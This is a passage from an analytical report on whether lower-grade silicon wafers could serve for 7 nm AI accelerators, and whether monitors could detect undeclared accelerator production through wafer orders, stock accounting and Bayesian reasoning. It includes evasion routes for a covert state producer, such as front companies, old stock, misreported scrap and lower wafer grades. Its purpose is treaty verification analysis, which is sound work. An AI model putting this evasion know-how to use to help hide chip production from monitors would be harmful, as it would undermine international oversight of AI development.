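A poor wafer can also cause failures that yield doesn't measure. A small pit or a trace of metal may weaken a transistor's insulation without breaking it, so the die passes its tests but fails months later. An operator running thousands of accelerators on one job would notice such failures, but no public data show how often a lower-grade wafer would cause them.

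### A missing epitaxial layer

A chip factory could in principle buy polished wafers and grow the epitaxial layer itself, since it already owns reactors that grow the thin layers in its transistors. This is an inference, and no public source describes a 7 nm producer doing so.

The number of machines would not be a serious obstacle. Suppose a single-wafer reactor takes five minutes per wafer, including loading, heating and cooling, and runs 80% of the time. It would process about 6,900 wafers a month, so two reactors could supply a factory that uses 10,000.

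Growing the starting layer well would be harder. It needs a much higher temperature than the transistor layers, so the producer would probably need separate reactors. The producer would also have to control the layer's thickness, especially at the rim, and inspect the surface for new defects. A company new to this would probably lose more dies at first than it would with bought epitaxial wafers.

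An advanced chip might not need an epitaxial layer at all. In a 2005 roadmap timeline of materials for leading-edge 300 mm chips, Huff and colleagues put several types of epitaxial wafer in the same category as annealed wafers and slowly pulled crystal. They thus saw epitaxy as one of several ways to get a good surface. But the timeline stopped at the 18 nm generation, and they could not have tested the alternatives on today's transistors.

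### Sorting and repolishing

Wafers from one production line vary, so a buyer could order an ordinary grade, measure every wafer, and keep the best. For example, suppose flatness at each wafer's worst site averages 35 nm across a shipment, with a standard deviation of 8 nm. If the values follow a bell curve, about 27% of the wafers would meet a 30 nm limit. A factory that needed 10,000 such wafers a month would have to buy about 37,000 and find a use for the rest. A company that also made legacy chips could use the rejects for those.

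Sorting wafers works only if some of them are already good enough. It would not help if the whole shipment shared a problem, such as the wrong oxygen content.

Repolishing is an established business. SEMI's *Specification for Polished Reclaimed Silicon Wafers* covers used wafers that have been restored, and it refers to separate standards for test wafers and premium wafers. Chip factories mostly use reclaimed wafers to test their machines. Whether a producer could repolish new wafers made for 28 nm chips to a leading-edge grade can only be inferred.

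Polishing can remove scratches and reduce roughness, and a machine that polishes one spot at a time can improve flatness. Polishing cannot remove voids from ordinary crystal, because they occur throughout the wafer and taking off material exposes more of them. It can also remove the surface layer that the buyer paid for. Taking off 5 µm would remove all of a 3 µm epitaxial layer, or half of the 10 µm void-free zone on some annealed wafers.

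### Comparison with losses from repeated patterning

For a producer without EUV, these losses may be small compared with those from the process itself. The American Enterprise Institute report cites a low estimate of 20% for the yield of SMIC's 5 nm process. At that yield, a wafer with 65 large dies would produce 13 good ones. A dirtier wafer with ten times as many defects, as in the second row of the table, would produce about 11.

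Huawei's target for 2026 is 1.6 million logic dies, according to the same report. If each die were 800 mm² and 20% of the dies made worked, Huawei would need about 123,000 wafers a year. The dirtier wafers would raise this to about 142,000. Improving the process yield from 20% to 60% would cut the 123,000 to about 41,000, so a producer with yields this low would gain far more from improving its process than from buying better wafers.

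The calculation assumes that wafer defects and process faults are independent. It may also count some wafer losses twice, because nobody outside SMIC knows which grade of wafer it uses, and the yield figure may already include some of those losses.

Wafer quality still matters commercially. The extra 19,000 wafers in this example might cost about $2 million to buy, but processing them would cost $190 million at $10,000 each. A normal chipmaker therefore has little reason to save money by buying lower-grade wafers, and would consider them mainly if it could not get better ones. A secret producer might also use them to hide what it was making.

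### What suppliers and chipmakers have said

Suppliers and users have disagreed about how much the starting wafer matters. The supplier SUMCO says AI logic needs wafers that its existing equipment cannot make. In the 2005 roadmap discussions, some users told Huff and colleagues that the incoming wafer might play "only a limited role" in performance.

Both views could be true. SUMCO described what its customers order, while the users described what worked in their factories. Customers may order very good wafers even if their processes would also run on worse ones, with more losses.

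SUMCO has a commercial interest in its claim and gave no yield figures. The 2005 users objected mainly to a strict particle limit, when the newest chips had flat transistors and features several times larger than today's. Their experience is good evidence that roadmap targets can overstate what a process needs, but it is weak evidence about whether 7 nm chips can be made on lower-grade wafers.

Chipmakers left surplus wafers meant for older logic in storage while leading-edge wafers were scarce. That doesn't settle the question either, because even a small difference in yield could explain it. If a new leading-edge wafer costs $150 and the finished wafer is worth $15,000, using a surplus wafer already in the warehouse would save $150, but losing 1% of the dies would cancel the saving. The chipmaker would leave the surplus in storage even if it yielded 98% as many working dies.

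Wafers of the older grade are therefore probably good enough to make some working 7 nm chips, particularly if they have low-defect surfaces and come from a good supplier. This is less certain for the newest processes, especially High-NA EUV, which has much less depth of focus.

### Why a producer might accept the losses

A commercial chipmaker has to sell its chips for more than they cost to make, and its customers can go to a competitor. A government that wants accelerators it cannot buy, or does not want to declare, may be willing to pay several times the market price to make them, because the alternative is having none.

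Some evidence suggests that government-backed chipmakers already behave like this. The American Enterprise Institute report says that SMIC and Huawei have been willing to absorb the high costs of making advanced chips without EUV. In Stock Alarm's transcript of SUMCO's February 2026 call, Chairman Mayuki Hashimoto said Chinese chipmakers use wafers "regardless of yields" because the government tells them to.

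Hashimoto's statement should be treated with some caution because SUMCO competes with Chinese wafer makers, and Hashimoto was explaining to an analyst why their growth made it hard to raise prices. The discussion was about commodity wafers, so the statement does not show that anyone makes 7 nm chips on a lower grade. The American Enterprise Institute's evidence is more relevant, but it concerns losses from lithography and doesn't mention wafers.

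Every failed die also uses up scanner time, chemicals and electricity, so money is not the only limit. The American Enterprise Institute estimates that the roughly 90 immersion scanners Chinese companies bought in 2024 could support several million 7 nm wafers a year. If so, China as a whole would have enough scanner capacity to waste many wafers. But these scanners also make legacy chips, and the estimate is based on their theoretical maximum speed.

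A secret factory would probably have only a few scanners, because more would be harder to hide. If those were already running at full capacity, the producer could not make up for defective dies by processing more wafers, so it might want the best wafers even more than a commercial factory does. A producer with spare equipment can be less selective. The choice of wafer may therefore depend more on capacity than on price.

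### Stocks of older wafers

A producer that can use older-grade wafers may not need to order new ones if it can draw on the surplus of wafers for older logic. According to Alpha Spread's transcript of SUMCO's November 2025 call, Hashimoto said memory makers' stocks were stabilising relative to their use but logic makers' stocks remained high. Alpha Spread's summary of the call gave 2027 as the earliest date for a return to normal.

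The problem was still growing three months later, in February, when Hashimoto said logic makers were buying more wafers than they put into production. Customers were planning to cut their purchases sharply, and he expected the correction to last until the end of 2026. SUMCO did not say how many wafers were in stock, so it is impossible to calculate how long the stock could have supplied a factory.

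Supply tightened later in the year. According to Quartr's September summary, some SUMCO customers were still reducing their stocks while others were adding to them because they feared shortages. Evertiq links third-quarter shipment growth partly to a recovery in industrial demand, which would use up some of the older wafers. Morningstar's *SUMCO Corp Analysis* reports that by 12 November SUMCO saw supply starting to tighten but considered prices too low to justify new long-term agreements.

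The surplus of older wafers has therefore probably shrunk, although no public source gives its current size. Shortages could also provide better evidence on whether lower-grade wafers can be substituted. If commercial chipmakers cannot get enough leading-edge wafers, some may try a lower grade and find out how many dies they lose.

### How long wafers keep

Silicon wafers have no fixed expiry date. Wafer World, a wafer vendor, says in *Factors That Could Make Stored Wafers Ineffective* (2022) that unused wafers can keep optimal performance for 18 months in controlled conditions. This figure is a rough commercial guideline, not a measured limit.

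A stored wafer's surface ages much faster than its crystal. A thin oxide slowly forms on the silicon, and plastic storage boxes give off organic vapours that settle on the surface and can weaken transistor insulation. Flatness, oxygen content and crystal defects hardly change at room temperature. A factory could probably restore many older wafers by cleaning them and some others by repolishing them, so wafers are unlikely to become useless at 18 months.

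Chipmakers' wafer stocks fit this view. In November 2025, the surplus looked likely to take more than a year to clear, and the companies would have had less reason to pay to store wafers they expected to spoil. They can use the oldest wafers first, though, so a large stock does not mean that any single wafer is stored for years.

A stockpile would not take up much space. A factory that uses 10,000 wafers a month would need 180,000 for 18 months, which would fit in 7,200 boxes of 25.

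## What a wafer order reveals about undeclared AI accelerators

A producer that needs leading-edge wafers and has no suitable stockpile must order them from a supplier. Whether monitors could recognise that order depends mostly on its size and on who else in the country buys the same grade.

### What verification proposals say about chip inputs

Researchers have published several detailed plans for checking that countries keep to an AI agreement. Most cover the inputs to chipmaking in some way, but none appears to propose tracking wafers by grade.

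*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a full draft treaty. Under Article VI, a new technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip factories and "key inputs to chip production". The aim is to track every new AI chip until it reaches a declared data centre, and to stop anyone from setting up an unmonitored supply chain. Monitoring would begin when factories make the logic chips and HBM, and continue through testing, packaging and assembly. Any factory the body could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Scher and colleagues name only one input, the EUV scanner, in their notes on the article, but they leave the exact definitions to a future annex, so negotiators could still add wafers.

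Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, considered a broader scheme in which intelligence agencies and an international body would track everything from raw materials to cleanroom components. They rated its feasibility as medium and thought it would take one to three years to prepare, but they doubted that the raw materials were specific enough to AI to be worth tracking. The same doubt applies to wafers, since most published wafer specifications for AI chips overlap with those for other chips.

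*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) suggests searching customs data for unusual movements of hardware, equipment or raw materials, such as a region suddenly importing far more AI chips than its declared data centres need. Monitors could compare wafer imports with the needs of declared factories in the same way. Wasil and colleagues note that a country could avoid the customs check by making its own chips. It would then have to import wafers, unless it made those too.

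*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) contains the proposal closest to monitoring wafer orders. A declared factory could under-report its output or install undeclared machines, or a country could build a secret factory. Inspectors would check a declared factory's purchases for undeclared "chip manufacturing materials", and would look for secret factories in the sales records of companies that supply chip factories. Wafers are a chip manufacturing material, but Baker does not mention them or their grades, and presents the scheme as an illustration of what is possible, not a recommendation.

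*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) has the most detailed list of inputs, as part of its proposal for an international register of critical components. The list includes scanners, design software, photomasks, process gases, light-sensitive resists, high-purity quartz parts and machines for bonding wafers together, but not the wafers themselves. It gives only examples, so the omission may not be deliberate.

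*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and sorts their policies into categories. The categories for controlling new chips include export controls on factory equipment, production caps and factory inspections, but none covers materials. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that a covert factory for frontier AI chips would be too large and complex to build today, and they expect this to remain true for some years. If they are right, monitors should worry less about hidden factories and more about what known factories are making.

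Scanners are a practical place to start. An EUV scanner costs well over $100 million and has one supplier, so monitors could follow each machine individually. Wafers would be harder to follow this way because they cost around $100 each and chipmakers buy millions every month.

### How many wafers a secret producer needs

Suppose a producer wants to make 100,000 accelerators in a year, each with two 800 mm² logic dies. That would be about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Koopmanschap and Barten give as the world total. A common approximation for the number of whole dies on a round wafer is:

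N = πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the die's area. The first term divides the wafer's area by the die's area, and the second subtracts the dies that the edge cuts off. For 800 mm² dies on a 300 mm wafer, this gives 88.4 − 23.6 = 64.8, or 64 whole dies.

If half of the dies work, each wafer provides 32 good ones, enough for 16 accelerators. The producer then needs 6,250 wafers a year, which would fit in 250 boxes. That is about 520 wafers a month, or about 0.1% of the 500,000 a month that SUMCO estimates for logic at 5 nm and below.

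The table shows how the total changes with die yield and size. The last two rows divide the same area of silicon among four smaller dies. The yields in those rows are based on the assumption that defects fall at random, so halving a die's area raises its yield to the square root of the old value, for example from 50% to 71%.

| Logic dies per accelerator | Share of dies that work | Accelerators per wafer | Wafers for 100,000 accelerators | Wafers a month |
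|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two of 800 mm² | 20% | 6.4 | 15,600 | 1,300 |
| Two of 800 mm² | 50% | 16 | 6,250 | 520 |
| Two of 800 mm² | 80% | 25.6 | 3,900 | 330 |
| Four of 400 mm² | 45% | 16 | 6,250 | 520 |
| Four of 400 mm² | 71% | 25.3 | 3,950 | 330 |

Even at a 20% yield, the producer needs only about 0.3% of SUMCO's estimate. If one accelerator in ten failed during packaging, the producer would need about 6,900 wafers instead of 6,250.

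Smaller programmes would be even harder to see. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that satellites can reliably detect data centres above about 10 MW, enough to power roughly 10,000 NVIDIA H100 accelerators. At 16 accelerators per wafer, a producer could make 10,000 from 625 wafers, or 25 boxes. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues sets a much lower threshold, requiring monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. If the secret accelerators were as fast as an H100, two wafers would yield enough to exceed it.

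HBM takes far more wafers than logic. If each accelerator uses 96 DRAM dies, 100,000 accelerators need 9.6 million dies. If each die measures 120 mm² and 60% of the dies end up in a working stack, a wafer holds 528 dies, of which about 317 are usable. The producer therefore needs about 30,300 DRAM wafers over the year, or 2,500 a month. The base dies would take roughly another 1,900 wafers if they were the same size and 80% of them worked. The same number of simpler accelerators, each with four stacks of eight dies, would need about 10,100 DRAM wafers.

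On these assumptions, the DRAM order is about five times as large as the logic order and equals at least 1% of SUMCO's estimate for all HBM. The DRAM order would still be hard to pick out among orders for ordinary DRAM, and the producer could avoid placing it by buying finished memory. Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reports that TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart several of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators and found parts from Samsung and SK hynix, and an older type of HBM.

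### When an order would be strong evidence

Bayes' rule shows how far an order should raise suspicion, given how often innocent buyers place similar ones:

odds after seeing the order = odds before × P(order if guilty) / P(order if innocent)

"Guilty" means the country is secretly making accelerators, and "innocent" means it is not. P(order if guilty) and P(order if innocent) are the chances that monitors would see such an order within a year in each case. The probabilities in the two examples below are invented, because nobody has the data to measure them.

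Suppose there is a 1% chance that a country with no declared leading-edge factory is making undeclared AI chips. If it is, monitors have only a 60% chance of seeing an order for leading-edge wafers, because the producer might use front companies, old stock or a lower grade of wafer. If it isn't, they still have a 0.2% chance of seeing such an order, perhaps from a research laboratory or a company that needs very flat wafers to calibrate a machine.

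If 10,000 countries each had a 1% chance of secretly making AI accelerators, about 100 would be making them, and monitors would see wafer orders from 60 of those. Monitors would also see orders from about 20 of the 9,900 innocent countries. Of the 80 countries with orders, 60 would be making accelerators, so seeing an order raises the probability that a country is doing so from 1% to about 75%.

In a country with many declared leading-edge factories, which make processors for phones, PCs and servers on the same grade of wafer as AI accelerators, the monitors are looking for an increase of about 520 wafers a month. Chipmakers often change their orders by more than that, so the monitors would have perhaps a 90% chance of seeing such an increase even if the country is innocent. Suppose the chance is 95% if it is guilty. Seeing the increase would then raise the probability of guilt only from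 1% to about 1.1%, or from 10% to 10.5%.

The result for the first country depends heavily on the assumptions. If the rate of innocent orders were 2% instead of 0.2%, the probability of guilt after an order would be about 23% instead of 75%. It would also be about 23% if the initial probability of guilt were 0.1%, which may be more realistic if covert factories are as impractical as Koopmanschap and Barten believe. Even 23% would justify asking the buyer for an explanation and perhaps inspecting the site.

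The monitors should also check where the wafers ended up. A trading company might have bought them for resale abroad, in which case any undeclared chip production would be in a different country.

Seeing no order would be only mildly reassuring. With the original numbers, it would lower the probability of guilt from 1% to about 0.4%, because a guilty country has a 40% chance of keeping its order hidden.

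### Why the order cannot show the chip design

Suppliers deliver wafers blank, and the factory adds the chip design later using photomasks. A phone processor and an accelerator that use the same process could therefore be made on wafers from the same box.

Scher and colleagues argue that AI chips are easy to distinguish from phone chips, even when factories make both with the same processes. An AI chip has a large amount of HBM and circuits specialised for multiplying matrices. But the factory builds the matrix circuits after it receives the wafer, and the packaging plant later attaches the HBM to the logic die. An inspector could therefore use these features to identify a finished accelerator, but not to tell whether a wafer order is for AI chips.

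Even a chip's manufacturer may not know who it is for. TSMC spokesperson Nina Kao told Taiwan News that the company ended all shipments to Huawei in mid-September 2020. Four years later, TechInsights found a TSMC die when it took apart Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator, according to Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025).

*TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Investigation* (Cao, 2025) reports, citing unnamed sources, that the die matched one TSMC had made for Sophgo, a Chinese chip company. TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop sending China any chips at 7 nm or below that could be used for AI. Sophgo denies being an intermediary and, according to heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei*, gave TSMC evidence that it had "nothing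 to do with the Huawei investigation".

*The Architecture of AI Leadership*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, states that Huawei allegedly obtained more than 2 million TSMC chips through front companies. TelecomLead's *TSMC faces $1 bn+ U.S. penalty over chip linked to Huawei*, which summarises a Reuters report, puts TSMC's production of the matching chip at nearly 3 million.

If each die measured 600 mm² and 70% of them worked, 3 million good dies would have taken about 48,000 wafers. That is nearly eight times as many as the hypothetical producer of 100,000 accelerators would need. TSMC does not publish its wafer orders, but these wafers probably did not stand out, because TSMC was already buying the same kind for other customers on the same process.

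Baker's search for undeclared purchases would probably have found nothing either. TSMC apparently believed its customer was legitimate, so it had no reason to leave the wafers or the finished dies out of its records. If the allegations are correct, the stated destination of the chips was false.

The design and the customer were better clues. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* points out that the die had tens of billions of transistors and must have been expensive to develop, yet it came from a little-known company with links to a designer of bitcoin mining hardware. TSMC has since become more careful, and it stopped working with PowerAIR, a Singapore company, after an internal investigation.

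US export rules now also put more weight on the design. Morales (2026), in *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*, reports that a new rule bars chip factories from relying on a customer's own figures for how powerful a chip is. The rule requires chip designers to prove that their products comply, and it covers processes as old as 16 nm. An AI agreement could require similar checks at declared factories, where they would probably be much more useful than wafer orders.

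### What monitors would need to see

To use wafer grades, monitors would need sales records from every supplier of 300 mm wafers. Each record would have to list the number of wafers, the factory that received them, the specification limits in the contract and the test methods used to check them.

Suppliers and chipmakers would resist handing over confidential specifications. As a compromise, suppliers could assign each sale to one of a few agreed classes, such as "leading-edge logic, epitaxial", and inspectors could check a random sample of sales against the contracts.

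Most large wafer suppliers are in Japan, Taiwan, Germany and South Korea, so a fairly small group of governments could provide much of the data. China is the main difficulty because it has its own wafer makers. If monitors suspected a Chinese factory of secret production, they might have to rely on records from a supplier under the same government. They would then need inspectors at the wafer plant as well as the chip factory.

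The monitors would also need each chip factory to declare its processes and the wafer grades it uses. They could then look for leading-edge wafers going to a factory that says it makes only legacy chips. Suppose a factory making undeclared AI chips has a 60% chance of showing this mismatch, and an innocent one has a 5% chance, perhaps because it accepted a better grade during a shortage. If the monitors initially put the chance of undeclared production at 1%, a mismatch would raise it to about 11%, which is enough to justify questions but not an accusation.

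Inspectors could also check whether the number of wafers adds up:

missing wafers = opening stock + deliveries − wafers started − wafers scrapped − closing stock

For example, a factory might begin a quarter with 40,000 wafers and receive 100,000 more. It reports starting production on 95,000, scrapping 500 and having 43,000 left, so 1,500 are missing. That is 500 a month, almost exactly what the hypothetical accelerator producer needs.

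The factory could hide the gap by claiming that it had scrapped 2,000 wafers instead of 500, so inspectors would have to see the scrap. They could use the individual number on each broken wafer to match it to delivery records. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* proposes that chipmakers record every wafer batch in a tamper-proof digital ledger, which could supply the figures for wafers started. Comparing these records could reveal missing wafers, but not wafers that the factory openly used for a chip it misdescribed.

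Wafer deliveries would also put an upper limit on a factory's output. Wasil and colleagues suggest estimating this limit from a factory's floor area or its number of lithography machines. Deliveries would often give a tighter limit, because factories don't always run at full capacity. The limit on accelerators would still be loose, because a factory could use its wafers for other chips. At 16 accelerators per wafer, a factory that received 50,000 wafers a month could make anywhere from zero to 800,000 accelerators a month.

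Finally, inspectors would need to measure some unused wafers to check that the records were honest. Baker gives a formula for deciding how many AI chips to inspect, and a simplified version works for wafers:

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − f)

Here f is the share of wafers with false labels, p is the desired chance of finding at least one, and n is the number to test. If 5% of the labels were false, inspectors would have to test 59 wafers for a 95% chance of finding one. If a factory received 150,000 wafers a month and only 520 had false labels, they would have to test about 860.

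The test would have to detect a clear difference between the two kinds of wafer, such as an epitaxial layer on a wafer labelled as polished. Flatness would be less reliable, since ordinary wafers may be much flatter than their contracts require.

### How nuclear export lists compare

Governments already monitor trade in goods that can serve both civilian industry and weapons programmes. Scher and colleagues cite two nuclear precedents for controlling inputs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty restricts the supply of nuclear material and of equipment "especially designed or prepared" for processing that material. Members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group coordinate their export controls and also restrict related technology that a buyer could divert to a weapons programme.

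Wafers would fit better on the Group's list of dual-use goods than among specially designed equipment, because the dual-use list often defines items by properties that a laboratory can measure. For example, it covers high-strength aluminium tubes more than 75 mm across because they could be used in centrifuges for enriching uranium. An AI agreement could likewise define a class of wafers by diameter, edge flatness and epitaxial layer.

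Aluminium tubes also show how such evidence can mislead. In 2002 US officials cited Iraq's attempts to buy tubes suitable for centrifuges as evidence of a nuclear weapons programme. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that Iraq had most likely wanted the tubes for conventional rockets. Leading-edge wafers have many more plausible uses than the tubes did.

Wafers are also traded in much larger volumes than specialised centrifuge parts, whose exports officials can examine individually. Leading-edge logic factories use hundreds of thousands of wafers a month, so governments would probably have to license continuing supply to approved factories and examine only unusual deliveries.

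Uranium and plutonium are also much closer to the forbidden product than wafers are. Every nuclear weapon needs one or the other, and inspectors can measure how much a declared site holds. Baker found no case of a country trying to divert a significant quantity of material from a site under full International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) safeguards. Inspectors could account for wafers in a similar way, but a factory may still make undeclared accelerators from wafers it openly uses.

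The IAEA's record of finding secret sites is weaker. Baker identified four countries where it had investigated what turned out to be undeclared nuclear facilities, and none of those investigations began mainly through the agency's ordinary procedures. In Syria, North Korea and Iran, they began mainly or entirely with tips from intelligence agencies. In Iraq, the IAEA had special powers from the UN Security Council after the Gulf War.

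Trade records can still help once a tip has pointed inspectors to a site. In one of Baker's examples, Syria told the IAEA that it had bought some material for hospital radiation therapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed the intended use as acid filtration. Inspectors could use wafer records to expose a false explanation in the same way, for instance if a factory claimed to make only car controllers but had been receiving leading-edge wafers for a year.
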